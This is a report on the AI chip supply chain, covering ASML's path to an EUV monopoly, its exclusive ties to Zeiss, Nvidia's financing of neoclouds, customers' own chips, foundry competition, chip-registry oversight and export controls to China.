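ASML began as a weak newcomer in a market that the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon came to dominate. The Dutch electronics company Philips set it up in 1984 as a joint venture with a chip equipment maker. ASML's first machine leaked oil and failed commercially, and by 1988 Philips was considering closing the company.

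Nikon and Canon made most of their own components. ASML could not afford to, so it bought optics and motors from other firms and assembled its machines from separate modules. According to Hacker's *How ASML took over the world*, Nikon's rival to ASML's 1991 machine, the PAS 5500, was more precise, but engineers could repair the PAS 5500 quickly on site by replacing a module. This was an important reason why IBM ordered it.

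ASML took the lead in the 2000s, when chipmakers' 193-nanometre light became too coarse to print the next generation of circuits. Nikon tried to move to 157 nanometres, which required lenses made of calcium fluoride, a brittle crystal that is difficult to polish. Burn Lin, a researcher at TSMC, advised ASML to keep the old light and sharpen the image by putting a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, a technique called immersion lithography. Nikon abandoned its 157-nanometre project in 2005, by which time ASML had 53% of the lithography market. ASML's machines could also measure one wafer while printing another, and ASML charged $55 million for a machine when Nikon's equivalent cost $30 million.

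Intel continued to buy immersion machines from Nikon as a second supplier alongside ASML, but this did not keep Nikon competitive. In 2024 ASML had 98.7% of the immersion market and Nikon had 1.3%, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. One large customer was probably not enough while TSMC was working mainly with ASML.

### The EUV consortium

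EUV gave Nikon and Canon another chance. Much of the early work was Japanese. In 1986, Hiroo Kinoshita of NTT, Japan's telephone company, presented images made with reflected soft X-rays, as EUV light was then called, but his audience seemed not to believe them. Nikon and Hitachi later joined NTT's research. In the United States, Bell Labs and the Department of Energy's national laboratories worked on the same idea, and Intel approved $200 million for its own EUV research in 1992 (VerWey 2024, *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*).

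When budget cuts threatened the national laboratories' programme in 1996, Intel organised a consortium, EUV LLC, to pay for it. EUV LLC started in 1997 and invested more than $270 million over six years. Its members bought shares, which gave them the right of first refusal on the machines that came out of the research.

Only American firms could join the consortium at first, and Silicon Valley Group, with 5% of the market, was the only established lithography company among them. The other members did not want to depend on such a small supplier, so in 1999 they let in ASML, which had 20%. ASML agreed to open an American research centre and to buy 55% of the components for machines sold in the United States from American suppliers. According to Hacker, nobody ever enforced that commitment. Nikon and Canon remained shut out because Americans feared Japanese competition.

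The consortium therefore had two members that might have made EUV machines. But Silicon Valley Group ran into cash-flow trouble, and ASML bought it in 2001, before either company had an EUV machine to sell. The takeover removed the most likely second source for EUV.

American policy thus helped create a monopoly on which American export controls now rely, although the exclusion of Nikon and Canon was probably not decisive. Nikon had lost its lead in immersion lithography for unrelated reasons, which left it without the income and customers that ASML later used to develop EUV. Both Japanese companies also shared little of their research with outsiders, so each had to solve every problem and pay for everything alone.

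Nikon must have left EUV later than 2008, the date Tom's Hardware gives. Nikon's *LithoVision Presentations Highlight EUV HVM Challenges* describes a spring 2011 meeting where Nikon reported progress on optics for a production machine and an Intel engineer presented an evaluation of Nikon's prototype. Nikon acknowledged in its 2013 annual report that the work had not gone to plan, and its later reports did not mention EUV.

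### Why three rivals paid for one supplier

ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes to research centres in 2006, but they were far too slow and unreliable for factories. In July 2012 ASML invited its largest customers to buy shares and help pay for its research. Intel joined immediately, and TSMC and Samsung followed in August. The table combines figures from ASML (2012) and TSMC (2012).

| Customer | Stake | Paid for shares | Promised for research |
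|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 15% | €2,513 million | €829 million |
| TSMC | 5% | €838 million | €276 million |
| Samsung | 3% | €503 million | €276 million |
| Total | 23% | €3,854 million | €1,381 million |

ASML returned all of the larger sum, the money from the shares, to its other shareholders, as ASML (2012) explained when Samsung joined. Only the €1.38 billion, spread over five years, went into development. Intel committed €553 million of its contribution to machines for larger, 450-millimetre wafers, which the industry never adopted. That left at most about €830 million for EUV, or €166 million a year. ASML's own research spending had passed $1 billion a year by 2015, so the customers' money helped, but ASML paid for most of the work.

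Intel, TSMC and Samsung would all have gained from having two EUV suppliers. But in 2012 they did not have even one that worked, and they needed EUV to limit the rise in the cost of making wafers. Dividing their money between ASML and Nikon might have delayed both. By one estimate, the industry had invested more than $20 billion in EUV by 2014, so €830 million would not have brought a second company level with ASML.

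The terms also gave the three rivals little reason to worry about one another. ASML promised to make the results available to every chipmaker without restriction, so none of the three could buy a head start. Their shares carried no votes except in extraordinary circumstances, and for six years no customer could own more than 19.9% of ASML. Smaller chipmakers benefited without investing, but the three biggest buyers gained enough to invest anyway.

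The shares also partly protected each investor against future price increases by ASML. Suppose ASML unexpectedly raised its price by €10 million a machine and sold ten machines to each of the three. Each customer would pay €100 million more, and ASML would earn an extra €300 million. Intel's 15% stake would entitle it to €45 million of that, TSMC's to €15 million and Samsung's to €9 million. The protection was substantial for Intel and slight for the other two, and it lasted only as long as they kept the shares.

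Intel paid 60% of the research money, but Samsung and TSMC began commercial production with EUV machines in 2019, and Intel did not until 2023. TSMC had worked especially closely with ASML's engineers, for example on producing the tin droplets in a new way that kept the machine's mirrors clean for longer.

### The ties that hold the monopoly together

ASML has since tied its most important suppliers to itself. It agreed to buy Cymer for $2.5 billion in 2012 and completed the purchase in 2013. This gave it control of the EUV light source, then the weakest part of the machine. Cymer also made lasers for other lithography companies, so ASML became a supplier to its own competitors.

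Carl Zeiss SMT, which makes the mirrors, is still a separate company. Under ASML's *Investment Agreement* (2016), ASML paid €1 billion for 24.9% of Carl Zeiss SMT, and the parent company, Zeiss, kept control. ASML also promised about €220 million for research and €540 million for factories and other supply-chain investment over six years, according to Electro Optics' *ASML invests €1 billion in Zeiss to boost EUV lithography*.

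A 2021 contract between ASML and Zeiss SMT, which ASML filed with US regulators, describes their relationship as "Two Companies – One Business". ASML lends Zeiss SMT money for new equipment over ten years at no more than 1% interest, pays in advance for materials and provides cash if Zeiss SMT runs short. Neither company may make the other's core components or have anyone else make them. Either can end the contract with a year's notice, but the exclusivity rules still apply afterwards, and Zeiss SMT must keep supplying its existing products.

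ASML has therefore given up the right to pay a second source to make projection optics, its most critical part, even though Zeiss SMT's production capacity limits ASML's output. ASML acknowledges in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that if Zeiss SMT ended the relationship, "we would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business".

The contract also restricts Zeiss SMT, but it is less clear how much. The published text shows no ban on Zeiss SMT selling its own optics to other lithography companies, though ASML removed parts of the exclusivity section before publication. But ASML's annual report refers to an "exclusive arrangement" with Zeiss SMT, and the AI Futures Project reports that ASML's contracts bar its core suppliers from providing EUV components to anyone else.

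ASML and Zeiss also used patents to keep Nikon out of EUV. In 2019 the three companies settled a long dispute over immersion machines. Under ASML's *Settlement and License Agreement* (2019), ASML paid Nikon €150 million, and ASML and Nikon agreed to pay each other 0.8% of the price of every immersion machine they sold. Nikon's licence to the other companies' patents excludes EUV equipment, while ASML's licence to Nikon's patents includes it. The royalty gives Nikon some income from the machines that displaced its own, which would be roughly $86 million on the 131 immersion machines that ASML shipped in 2025 at an average price of about $82.5 million.

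### What the suppliers would do without the contracts

Bargaining theory suggests that Zeiss SMT would like a second buyer for its EUV mirrors, but no company in the coalition is an obvious candidate. Nikon and Canon have given up on EUV, and both make their own lenses. A new Western company would take years to need mirrors in quantity, and Zeiss SMT already struggles to make enough for ASML. Even without the contracts, Zeiss SMT would probably keep selling its EUV mirrors only to ASML for several years.

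The buyers with an immediate need are in China. The government-backed project to build a Chinese EUV machine has reportedly bought parts from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets, through intermediaries that concealed the buyer. Export controls should stop Zeiss SMT from selling mirrors directly to that project, with or without an exclusivity clause. The clause still helps because it gives ASML a commercial reason to watch for leaks that governments might miss. It would also remain in place if a government loosened its rules.

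ASML's other suppliers are freer to work with a rival. Hacker reports that ASML wants its suppliers to get no more than 25% of their revenue from it, so that they can survive a downturn in the chip industry. A supplier within that limit is also less dependent on ASML's goodwill. Trumpf, which makes the laser for the EUV light source, sells lasers to many industries and could presumably adapt one for a rival. But its vice-chairman has described Trumpf and ASML as practically a merged company, and a rival would still need someone to make the mirrors.

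Several other parts of the EUV supply chain are already open to a newcomer. VerWey's supplier table lists two Japanese makers of blank masks, AGC and Hoya, and at least six companies that make light-sensitive coatings. These companies sell to chipmakers or mask makers, so a new lithography company's customers could buy from them directly. ASML's ties to its suppliers matter most for the mirrors and the light source, which are also the hardest parts to copy.

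Governments that wanted a second EUV supplier inside the coalition would therefore have to do more than subsidize it. They would also need to persuade Zeiss to supply it with optics, or pay for a new optics company. Governments that want to preserve the chokepoint get some of the benefit of a policy without having to enforce it, for as long as ASML and Zeiss find their arrangement profitable.

### Challengers inside the coalition

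The American start-up xLight is trying to replace only the light source in ASML's EUV machines. It plans to generate the light with a particle accelerator and pipe it to the machines. In December 2025 the US Commerce Department signed a letter of intent to provide up to $150 million for a stake in xLight. If xLight succeeds, ASML would have an alternative to Cymer's light source but would still be the only maker of EUV machines. American leverage over ASML would change little, since Cymer is also in the United States.

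Substrate, another American start-up, wants to replace the whole machine with one that uses X-rays. In 2025 it raised $100 million from investors including Founders Fund, the venture capital firm Peter Thiel co-founded, and published pictures of finely printed test patterns. It plans to run its own factories, so it would compete with TSMC as well as ASML. IBM and NTT worked on an older form of X-ray lithography in the 1980s and 1990s but abandoned it because they could not solve the problems with its masks. Substrate may have a better method, but test patterns do not show that it can produce chips commercially. ASML took 13 years to get from its first EUV prototypes to commercial production, and three of the world's largest chipmakers helped for much of that time.

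The AI Futures Project describes xLight as still developing its light source and Substrate's attempt as more speculative. Neither start-up is a second source yet, because neither has a machine working in a commercial chip factory.

Canon sells a nanoimprint machine that presses a patterned stamp into a coating on the wafer and needs no EUV light or mirrors. Canon spent more than a decade developing it. Fortune (2024) reported Canon's claims that the machine could already make 5-nanometre chips, would cost a fraction as much as an EUV machine and used much less power.

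Those claims have not held up well. Koch and Patel (2025), in *Nanoimprint Lithography*, concede that the method could in theory match or exceed EUV, but they see serious practical problems with no clear solution. Roughness in the stamp, for example, carries over to the chip and can cause short circuits. Nanoimprint is also slow, at about 25 wafers an hour for one machine and 100 for a cluster (Bits&Chips 2025), while ASML's current standard EUV machine prints 220. Some chipmakers may use nanoimprint for simpler products, but it is unlikely to give TSMC much leverage over ASML.

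Nikon's plan is less ambitious and more credible, since the company already knows how to build immersion machines. According to Tom's Hardware, it intends to launch a new one in its 2028 fiscal year that will cost less and work alongside ASML's installed machines. Chipmakers use immersion machines for most printing steps, even on the most advanced chips. If Nikon succeeded, ASML would keep its EUV monopoly, but the United States would need Japan's cooperation even more than it does now to keep immersion machines out of Chinese factories.

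## Company conduct since 2023: foundries, chips, memory and clouds

The AI boom has given the biggest firms in the chip supply chain the money to act on the motives that bargaining theory describes. Nvidia alone reported $107.6 billion in data-centre sales in the three months to late October 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. If customers and suppliers inside the coalition want to create rivals for one another, some results should have appeared in the past three years.

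### Supplier shares in 2023 and 2026

The table sets TrendForce's 2023 estimates for foundries and memory, and Synergy Research Group's for clouds, beside the most recent figures.

| Step | 2023 | Most recent |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML 100% | ASML 100% |
| Foundries (chips of every generation) | TSMC 61%, Samsung 11% | TSMC 72%, Samsung 6% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 53%, Samsung 38%, Micron 9% | SK Hynix 57%, Samsung 22%, Micron 21% |
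| Cloud infrastructure | Top three firms, about 66% | Top three firms, 63% |

Concentration fell slightly among cloud providers and rose among foundries. In memory, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index fell only slightly, from 4,334 to 4,174, because Micron gained most of the market share Samsung lost.

AI processors are harder to compare. Google and Amazon mostly rent out the chips they design or use them internally, so those chips never appear as sales. Akimitsu puts one firm's market share at 86%, but that figure comes from a 2021 study. Nvidia has certainly lost some business to its customers' own designs since then, though its revenue has grown so fast that the loss is hard to see.

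### Nvidia's money in the smaller clouds

The industry calls the largest cloud companies hyperscalers. Neoclouds are newer companies that borrow heavily to buy Nvidia's chips and rent out the computing power. Both measure their size in gigawatts of electrical power. In August 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $60 billion, of which about $40 billion goes to Nvidia if the centre uses Nvidia's newest systems.

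In January 2026 Nvidia bought $2 billion of shares in CoreWeave, an American neocloud, at $87.20 each. CoreWeave (2026) announced the purchase along with a plan to build more than 5 gigawatts of capacity by 2030. At Huang's price per gigawatt, that would cost over $300 billion, so Nvidia's investment would cover less than 1% of it.

Nvidia made a similar deal in March with Amsterdam-based Nebius. It paid the $2 billion in advance for the right to receive shares, through prefunded warrants, according to Morgan Lewis (2026), the law firm that advised Nebius. Nvidia's earlier stake was about 0.5%, worth around $33 million (The Next Web, 2026). By November it was 9.3%, a holding that *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes as passive.

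Nvidia's guarantees to neoclouds matter more than its shares in them. A lender will usually finance a data centre only if one reliable customer has agreed to rent all of it for years. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, described an alternative in which Nvidia promises to pay for part of the capacity if nobody else does, and in return takes a share of whatever the neocloud earns above that minimum. For example, if Nvidia guarantees 40 a year and takes a fifth of anything above it, Nvidia collects 12 when the data centre earns 100 and pays 10 when it earns 30. Kress pointed out that Nvidia gets paid twice, once for the chips and again from the rent.

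The best-known total for all this support, more than $170 billion, comes from The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*. The headline overstates the neoclouds' share. Dina's *Huang* (2026) explains that the total also covers other large customers and includes only a little over $7 billion of direct investment in AI clouds. The rest is up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments. Up to $105 billion of Nvidia's credit support is for one campus in Ohio that OpenAI will use, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2'26–FY'27 earnings*. Nvidia's guarantees on neoclouds' leases were at most $3.5 billion in July, according to Kress's commentary, quoted by Jon Peddie Research.

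Even so, the neoclouds have grown quickly. Nvidia expected their combined capacity to rise from about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 8 at the end of 2026.

### Whether Nvidia wants a divided cloud market

Bargaining theory suggests why Nvidia might favor neoclouds. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Nvidia's largest customers, but they also design AI chips that could replace Nvidia's, which neoclouds don't do. *The NeoCloud Hypothesis* (bepresearch, 2026), an investor newsletter, argues that this makes CoreWeave and Oracle (an older software company that has become a large AI cloud) Nvidia's real distribution partners. Oracle has sold its stake in a chip designer and says it will be neutral between suppliers. Sequoia's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, an interview with the founder of the chip-research firm, says Huang wants to engineer a "multipolar world" of clouds.

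When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested in April 2026 that Nvidia was using scarce chips to fracture the market, Huang replied that the premise was wrong. According to Huang, Nvidia supplies customers in the order they place purchase orders, though it may skip one whose data centre isn't ready. He said Nvidia invests in neoclouds because they need help to get started, and that it tries not to pick winners. But he also said that CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's support.

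Huang added that selling to the highest bidder is bad business practice and that Nvidia never does it. This policy leaves more room for favouritism than he implied. If Nvidia doesn't raise prices enough to bring demand down to supply, it has to decide which customers go without. It can use a queue, but judging whose data centre is ready requires discretion, and outsiders can't check how Nvidia uses it.

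Nvidia's sales figures give a rough check on the bargaining theory. In the quarter to October 2026, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of data-centre products and everyone else bought $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Sales to everyone else had grown 195% in a year and total data-centre sales 110%, which implies that the hyperscalers' share fell from about 69% to 56%. That is a big change for one year, in the direction the theory predicts.

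In the most recent quarter, hyperscalers accounted for about 60% of Nvidia's growth, although Nvidia had forecast that its other customers would provide most of it. The first customers for Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems included CoreWeave and Nebius, but also Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Amazon has arranged to install 2 million more Nvidia processors by mid-2028. If Nvidia is trying to limit the hyperscalers' supply of chips, it is doing so only mildly.

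Some of the demand from neoclouds also comes from hyperscalers, which rent neocloud capacity to supplement what they can build. Other customers want a local company. Kress said that a country will give land and power to a regional cloud in ways it never would to a foreign hyperscaler. Both support the simpler explanation that neoclouds serve demand the hyperscalers could not meet.

A shortage of chips explains why hyperscalers can't buy all they want, but not why Nvidia pays to create more buyers when it could sell every chip without them. In August, Nvidia expected demand to double over the following year but its own supply to allow growth of only 70%. It must therefore be paying for something other than immediate sales.

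Nvidia may want places to put future chips. Huang said that land, power and buildings now have to be secured two or three years ahead, and the leases Nvidia has signed begin in its 2028 and 2029 fiscal years, by which time chips may be less scarce. It may also want the return on the investments themselves, or a stronger bargaining position for when hyperscalers can fill their data centres with their own chips. These motives don't conflict, and Nvidia probably has all three.

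The neoclouds' difficulties in autumn 2026 offer some further evidence of how determined Nvidia is to keep the cloud market divided. CoreWeave, Nebius and Iren, another neocloud, lost more than half their stock-market value in three months, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's stock pops* (2026). Firmus, an Australian neocloud, abandoned a stock-market listing, and Nvidia was reportedly discussing investing hundreds of millions of dollars in it. But Kress, who was interim chief executive in November, said Nvidia would be "disciplined and selective" about further support. A company determined to keep the market divided would presumably offer more help as the neoclouds it supported weakened. Nvidia may not be that determined, or it may be confident that enough of them will survive.

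### Customers that design their own chips

Google has designed its own AI processors, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), for about a decade. Amazon's equivalent is Trainium and Microsoft's is Maia, whose second generation was in use by early 2026. OpenAI also has its own chip project. In August, an analyst asked Huang about OpenAI's claim that its chip, Jalapeño, beats Nvidia's previous generation.

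Huang and Dwarkesh Patel disagreed about how much a customer can save this way. Patel argued that Nvidia's gross margin is about 70%, so a customer's own chip can be much worse and still be worth making. At that margin, a chip that costs $30 to make sells for $100, so a customer that paid only the manufacturing cost would break even with a chip that did 30% as much work. Huang replied that customers usually pay another company, such as Broadcom, to help design the chip, and that these companies earn margins of about 65%. At that margin, the same chip would cost the customer about $86 and would have to do 86% as much work to break even. Savings therefore depend mostly on how much of the design a customer can do itself.

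Rental prices suggest the saving is real but moderate. In the Sequoia interview, Dylan Patel estimated that Amazon rents out Trainium for less than $10 billion per gigawatt a year, compared with the usual $12–13 billion for Nvidia's processors before the 2026 shortage. But Google, which has the most mature alternative to Nvidia, has agreed to rent Nvidia processors from SpaceX at around $25 billion per gigawatt, which implies it is short of computing power of any kind. Patel also thinks AI labs don't know what kind of model they will be training in a year, so they want some general-purpose chips in case a specialised design turns out to be wrong.

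Much of the growth in customers' own chips depends on Anthropic. It has ordered several gigawatts of TPUs, and Huang claimed that without it neither TPUs nor Trainium would be growing at all. This dependence came about through investment. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how Amazon committed $8 billion to Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 and became its main cloud and training partner. Anthropic also agreed to buy Trainium chips. Huang said it was his mistake that Nvidia had not invested in Anthropic early enough to prevent this, and that he would not repeat it. By August 2026 Nvidia had put nearly $50 billion into leading AI developers.

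Amazon and Google paid to create a large user for their chips, and Nvidia now pays to keep such users. These payments are the clearest evidence of strategic behaviour by any firm in the chain. Nvidia's investments would make little sense if it only wanted to sell this year's chips.

OpenAI's agreement with AMD shows a customer using the same competition to its advantage. In September 2025 OpenAI and Nvidia announced a letter of intent for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Two weeks later OpenAI agreed to buy up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's processors. In return AMD gave it warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI can buy the shares in stages as it installs the chips and AMD's share price rises. The last stage requires a share price of $600, at which the whole holding would be worth $96 billion.

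The shares help solve the free-rider problem that normally discourages buyers from sponsoring a new supplier. If OpenAI's orders make AMD a credible rival to Nvidia, every buyer of AI chips gains from the competition, but only OpenAI owns the warrants. OpenAI has not replaced Nvidia with AMD. By August 2026, its existing and planned commitments to Nvidia came to about 12 gigawatts, twice the AMD order.

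Nvidia's gross margin rose from 73.4% to 74.8% in the year to October 2026, which suggests that these alternatives have not strengthened its customers much. Nvidia expects the margin to fall to 71–72% in the following quarter but attributes this to memory prices. Customers' own chips may still keep Nvidia's prices lower than they would otherwise be, though nobody can observe what it would charge without them.

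### Memory makers and Intel

Nvidia's dealings with memory makers look like a standard case of second sourcing. SK Hynix supplied nearly all the HBM for Nvidia's leading processors in 2023. Micron became a supplier in 2024, and Samsung, whose newer memory took longer to pass Nvidia's tests, followed in 2025. A buyer with three suppliers should be able to make them compete for its orders.

In 2026, threatening to switch suppliers didn't work because the others had no spare capacity. Kress described conditions in the memory market as "extreme", with prices rising faster than Nvidia had expected and likely to rise further in 2027. For now, having three HBM makers gets Nvidia more volume but little discount. That may change in the next glut, which the memory industry has always had sooner or later.

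As Nvidia shifted towards Micron, the American share of HBM supply rose from 9% to 21%, and the US government now has direct authority over that share. But any restriction on HBM that leaves out South Korea would still fail.

In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy $5 billion of Intel shares at $23.28 each, but the agreement did not commit it to have its AI chips made in Intel's factories. The agreement covered products, chiefly Intel processors for Nvidia's data-centre systems and personal-computer chips that combine both firms' designs. The stake is easy to mistake for a customer's sponsorship of a second foundry, because Intel is one of only two companies with any prospect of competing with TSMC at the leading edge.

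By October 2026 Nvidia had committed $390 billion to buying supplies and manufacturing capacity (Shilov 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Its investment in Intel equals only about 1.3% of that. Politics may explain the investment better than bargaining does, because the US government had taken a stake of roughly 10% in Intel a month before Nvidia's announcement, and Nvidia needed Washington's goodwill for its export licences.

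### Orders for TSMC's rivals

TSMC's customers have reason to want another foundry, and some have placed orders with Intel or Samsung. Microsoft said in February 2024 that it would make a chip with Intel's 18A process, which competes with TSMC's 2-nanometre generation, and Amazon announced an 18A chip for connecting AI processors that September. In July 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract with Samsung, running to 2033, for chips from a new factory in Taylor, Texas. Nvidia became a Samsung customer by licensing technology from Groq, a start-up whose chip Samsung makes. The chip generates responses for individual users very quickly, and Nvidia put it into full production in 2026.

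These orders are small or peripheral. Tesla's contract is worth about $2 billion a year. Huang expects most data centres to use only Vera Rubin systems, without the Groq chip, and TSMC makes the Vera Rubin processors. TSMC also makes the main AI processors of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and AMD, so the customers that compete hardest with Nvidia have added to TSMC's orders. This helps explain why TSMC's share rose while its customers were looking for alternatives.

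Trust may also discourage customers from leaving TSMC. Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that Nvidia and TSMC have worked together for almost 30 years without a legal contract and settle their differences by "rough justice". A customer with that kind of relationship might lose more by moving a major product to a rival foundry than it would gain from a lower price, especially when capacity is short and TSMC decides who gets it.

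Governments have done more than customers to sustain alternatives to TSMC. In late 2024 the US government finalised grants of up to $7.9 billion for Intel, $6.6 billion for TSMC and $4.7 billion for Samsung. By spring 2025 Japan had promised about ¥1.7 trillion, which no private customer would have paid, to Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips from scratch. The American grants went to TSMC, the market leader, as well as its challengers, so their purpose was to bring factories to the United States rather than to weaken TSMC.

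### Who buys ASML's newest machines

ASML's latest EUV machines, called High-NA, use larger mirrors that gather light from a wider angle. This raises the numerical aperture, a measure of that angle, from 0.33 to 0.55. The smallest line a machine can print is proportional to the wavelength of its light divided by the numerical aperture. The wavelength is unchanged, so the limit falls by 40%, from about 13 nanometres to 8. A High-NA machine costs around €350 million, roughly twice as much as a standard EUV machine.

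Intel, then well behind TSMC, received ASML's first High-NA EUV lithography machine at the end of 2023. SK Hynix installed one intended for mass production in 2025, and Samsung also bought early machines. TSMC took one for research, but its managers complained about the price and planned their next generations of chips without it.

ASML benefits from having several leading-edge customers. TSMC can get more out of the older machines than anyone else, so it has the least need to upgrade. If it were the only buyer, it could make ASML wait years for a return on High-NA or demand a large discount. Intel and the memory makers buy the machine in the meantime and give ASML factories in which to improve it, as Samsung did for toolmakers when it moved early to larger wafers.

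But ASML has not paid to create these customers. Intel and Samsung were buying lithography machines long before EUV, and governments support Rapidus. A supplier with several years of orders and no competitor may not need to spend money to strengthen its bargaining position.

### Telling the motives apart

Shortage, bargaining and subsidy often lead firms to do the same things, and companies are seldom candid about their motives. How firms act when conditions change would therefore be better evidence of the cause than what they say. The table gives the most likely main cause at each step and an observation that would count against it.

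| Step | Likeliest main cause since 2023 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Neoclouds | Shortage, with a bargaining motive behind the financing | Nvidia stops all support once chips are plentiful (no bargaining motive), or increases it (a strong one) |
| Customers' own chips | Bargaining and cost | Hyperscalers cancel their designs once they can buy enough from Nvidia |
| HBM | Shortage | Nvidia pays extra to keep a third maker in business during a glut |
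| Second foundries | Subsidy | Customers move main AI processors to a rival that gets no government money |

Contract prices would be the most useful evidence. In the bargaining models, a supplier often gives weak buyers better terms to strengthen them against a dominant one. If Nvidia charged CoreWeave less than Microsoft for the same chips and volume, shortage could not explain the difference. These prices are secret, but a competition authority could demand them. The OECD notes that enforcement in this industry has been limited so far. It also warns that partnerships can extend a firm's market power without reaching the thresholds for merger notification.

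### More firms to oversee, few factories

Changes since 2023 have made oversight more laborious downstream, but it remains almost as feasible upstream. Belfield's proposed chip registry would have started with reports from six companies, but it would now also need reports from AMD, OpenAI and probably some of the design partners. Google alone has three TPU programmes, one with Broadcom, one with the Taiwanese firm MediaTek and a third that Dylan Patel would not describe. But TSMC was already on Belfield's list, and its records would show how many AI processors it made for each of these companies.

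TSMC can't say where those chips end up, so regulators still need reports from the clouds. Those reports have become harder to get. Nvidia's regional partners include Firebird in Armenia, Cassava in several African countries, Yotta and Neysa in India, and YTL in Malaysia. None of these countries belongs to the coalition. Washington can set conditions when it licenses an export, but once the chips are running, an inspector needs the host government's permission.

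Neoclouds also fail more easily than hyperscalers. Nvidia argues that its guarantees carry little risk because its chips are "fungible and durable" and can go to another customer. This also means that a bankruptcy could move tens of thousands of registered chips to new owners within weeks, and a registry that records only first sales would soon be out of date.

Having several chip designers is a bigger problem for on-chip monitoring. When Nvidia designed nearly every AI chip, a government had to persuade only Nvidia, which would be monitoring its customers. Now it would also have to persuade Google and Amazon, which design different chips and would be monitoring their own data centres. A government could instead tell TSMC to refuse designs that lack the feature, but TSMC would then have to check designs that its customers keep secret.

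Nvidia's financial ties to its customers are a less visible problem, because many schemes rely on the chip seller to notice and refuse suspicious customers. Nvidia holds $99 billion of shares in companies that buy its chips, and it now shares the revenue of some neoclouds and guarantees the rent of others. If it cut off one of these companies, it would lose more than the chip sales. It also knows more about their business than an ordinary supplier would, so it could be a useful source of information if the law required it to report.

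### More factories or fewer

Governments that subsidise new foundries are mainly worried about losing the existing ones. According to the 2021 study that Akimitsu cites, 92% of leading-edge logic manufacturing was in Taiwan, where an earthquake, a blockade or a war could cut off supply. Barnett, by contrast, argues for keeping manufacturing concentrated, because every additional country with a capable factory is another government that has to agree to any restriction.

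To illustrate the trade-off, suppose each country with leading-edge factories has a 10% chance of being unable to supply chips in a crisis and a separate 10% chance of refusing to join a halt in production.

| Countries with factories | Chance that all supply is lost | Chance that all agree to a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 1% | 81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 73% |

Most of the gain in security comes from the second country, while each country after it weakens governance further. The numbers are invented, and the assumption that countries decide independently is too pessimistic about allies, who would probably negotiate a halt together. The calculation also overstates resilience, because a second country with a tenth of Taiwan's capacity could not replace it.

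The choice is less stark as long as ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. Factories in Arizona, Texas and Hokkaido all need its spare parts and engineers, so the Dutch and American governments could slow a reluctant member's production within months, though not stop it at once. A new foundry inside the coalition weakens governance much less than a second maker of EUV machines would.

Governments can also use subsidies to secure some governance. American grants already bar recipients from substantially expanding advanced chipmaking in China for ten years. The same contracts could require a factory to report its output of AI chips or admit inspectors, and a company is most likely to accept such terms while it still needs the money. The subsidy terms would then include Barnett's minimum condition, that chipmaking equipment should spread only to countries likely to accept inspection.

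## Export controls as a test of suppliers' incentives

Since 2019, governments have repeatedly stopped chip and equipment companies from selling to Chinese customers who were willing to pay. The companies' responses give a rough test of what suppliers want. A company that feared it was building up a future rival might have welcomed an excuse to stop selling, while one that mainly wanted revenue would sell whatever was still legal and lobby for looser rules.

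Export controls are a messy test because the AI boom and heavy Chinese subsidies came in the same years. Some comparisons are still possible because American toolmakers have faced stricter rules than Dutch and Japanese ones, and China can replace some kinds of machine much more easily than others.

### The rules so far

| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Under American pressure, the Dutch government withholds the licence ASML needs to ship an EUV machine to China |
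| 2020 | The US stops foundries that use American technology from making Huawei's chips, and restricts sales to SMIC |
| October 2022 | The US restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making advanced chips, and stops Americans from servicing those tools |
| July and September 2023 | Japan requires licences for 23 types of equipment, and the Netherlands for ASML's better immersion DUV machines |
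| October 2023 | The US tightens its limits on AI chips, which catches the versions Nvidia had designed for China |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands extends its licensing to two older immersion models |
| December 2024 | The US restricts HBM and more kinds of tool |
| 2025 | The US blocks Nvidia's H20 chip, then allows it for a share of the revenue, and in December says it will allow the stronger H200 on similar terms |
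| Late 2026 | The US adds controls on chip shipments and remote access to chips in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil |

The last row comes from Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026). Washington has been less active on chipmaking equipment. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a newsletter article about a bill that would write equipment controls into law, notes that the US had made no substantive change to those controls since December 2024.

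Almost every rule left something legal to sell, and some gave buyers months of warning.

### What toolmakers sold to China

ASML's sales to China more than doubled in 2023, the year the Dutch licensing rules took effect, and rose again in 2024.

| Period | ASML's sales to China | Share of its net sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | €2.7 billion | 15% |
| 2022 | €2.9 billion | 14% |
| 2023 | €7.3 billion | 26% |
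| 2024 | €10.2 billion | 36% |
| First half of 2026 | | About 16% |

AlgeriaTech's *Beyond EUV* gives a share of 33% for 2025, but this probably counts only machines and excludes servicing, so it doesn't belong in the same column.

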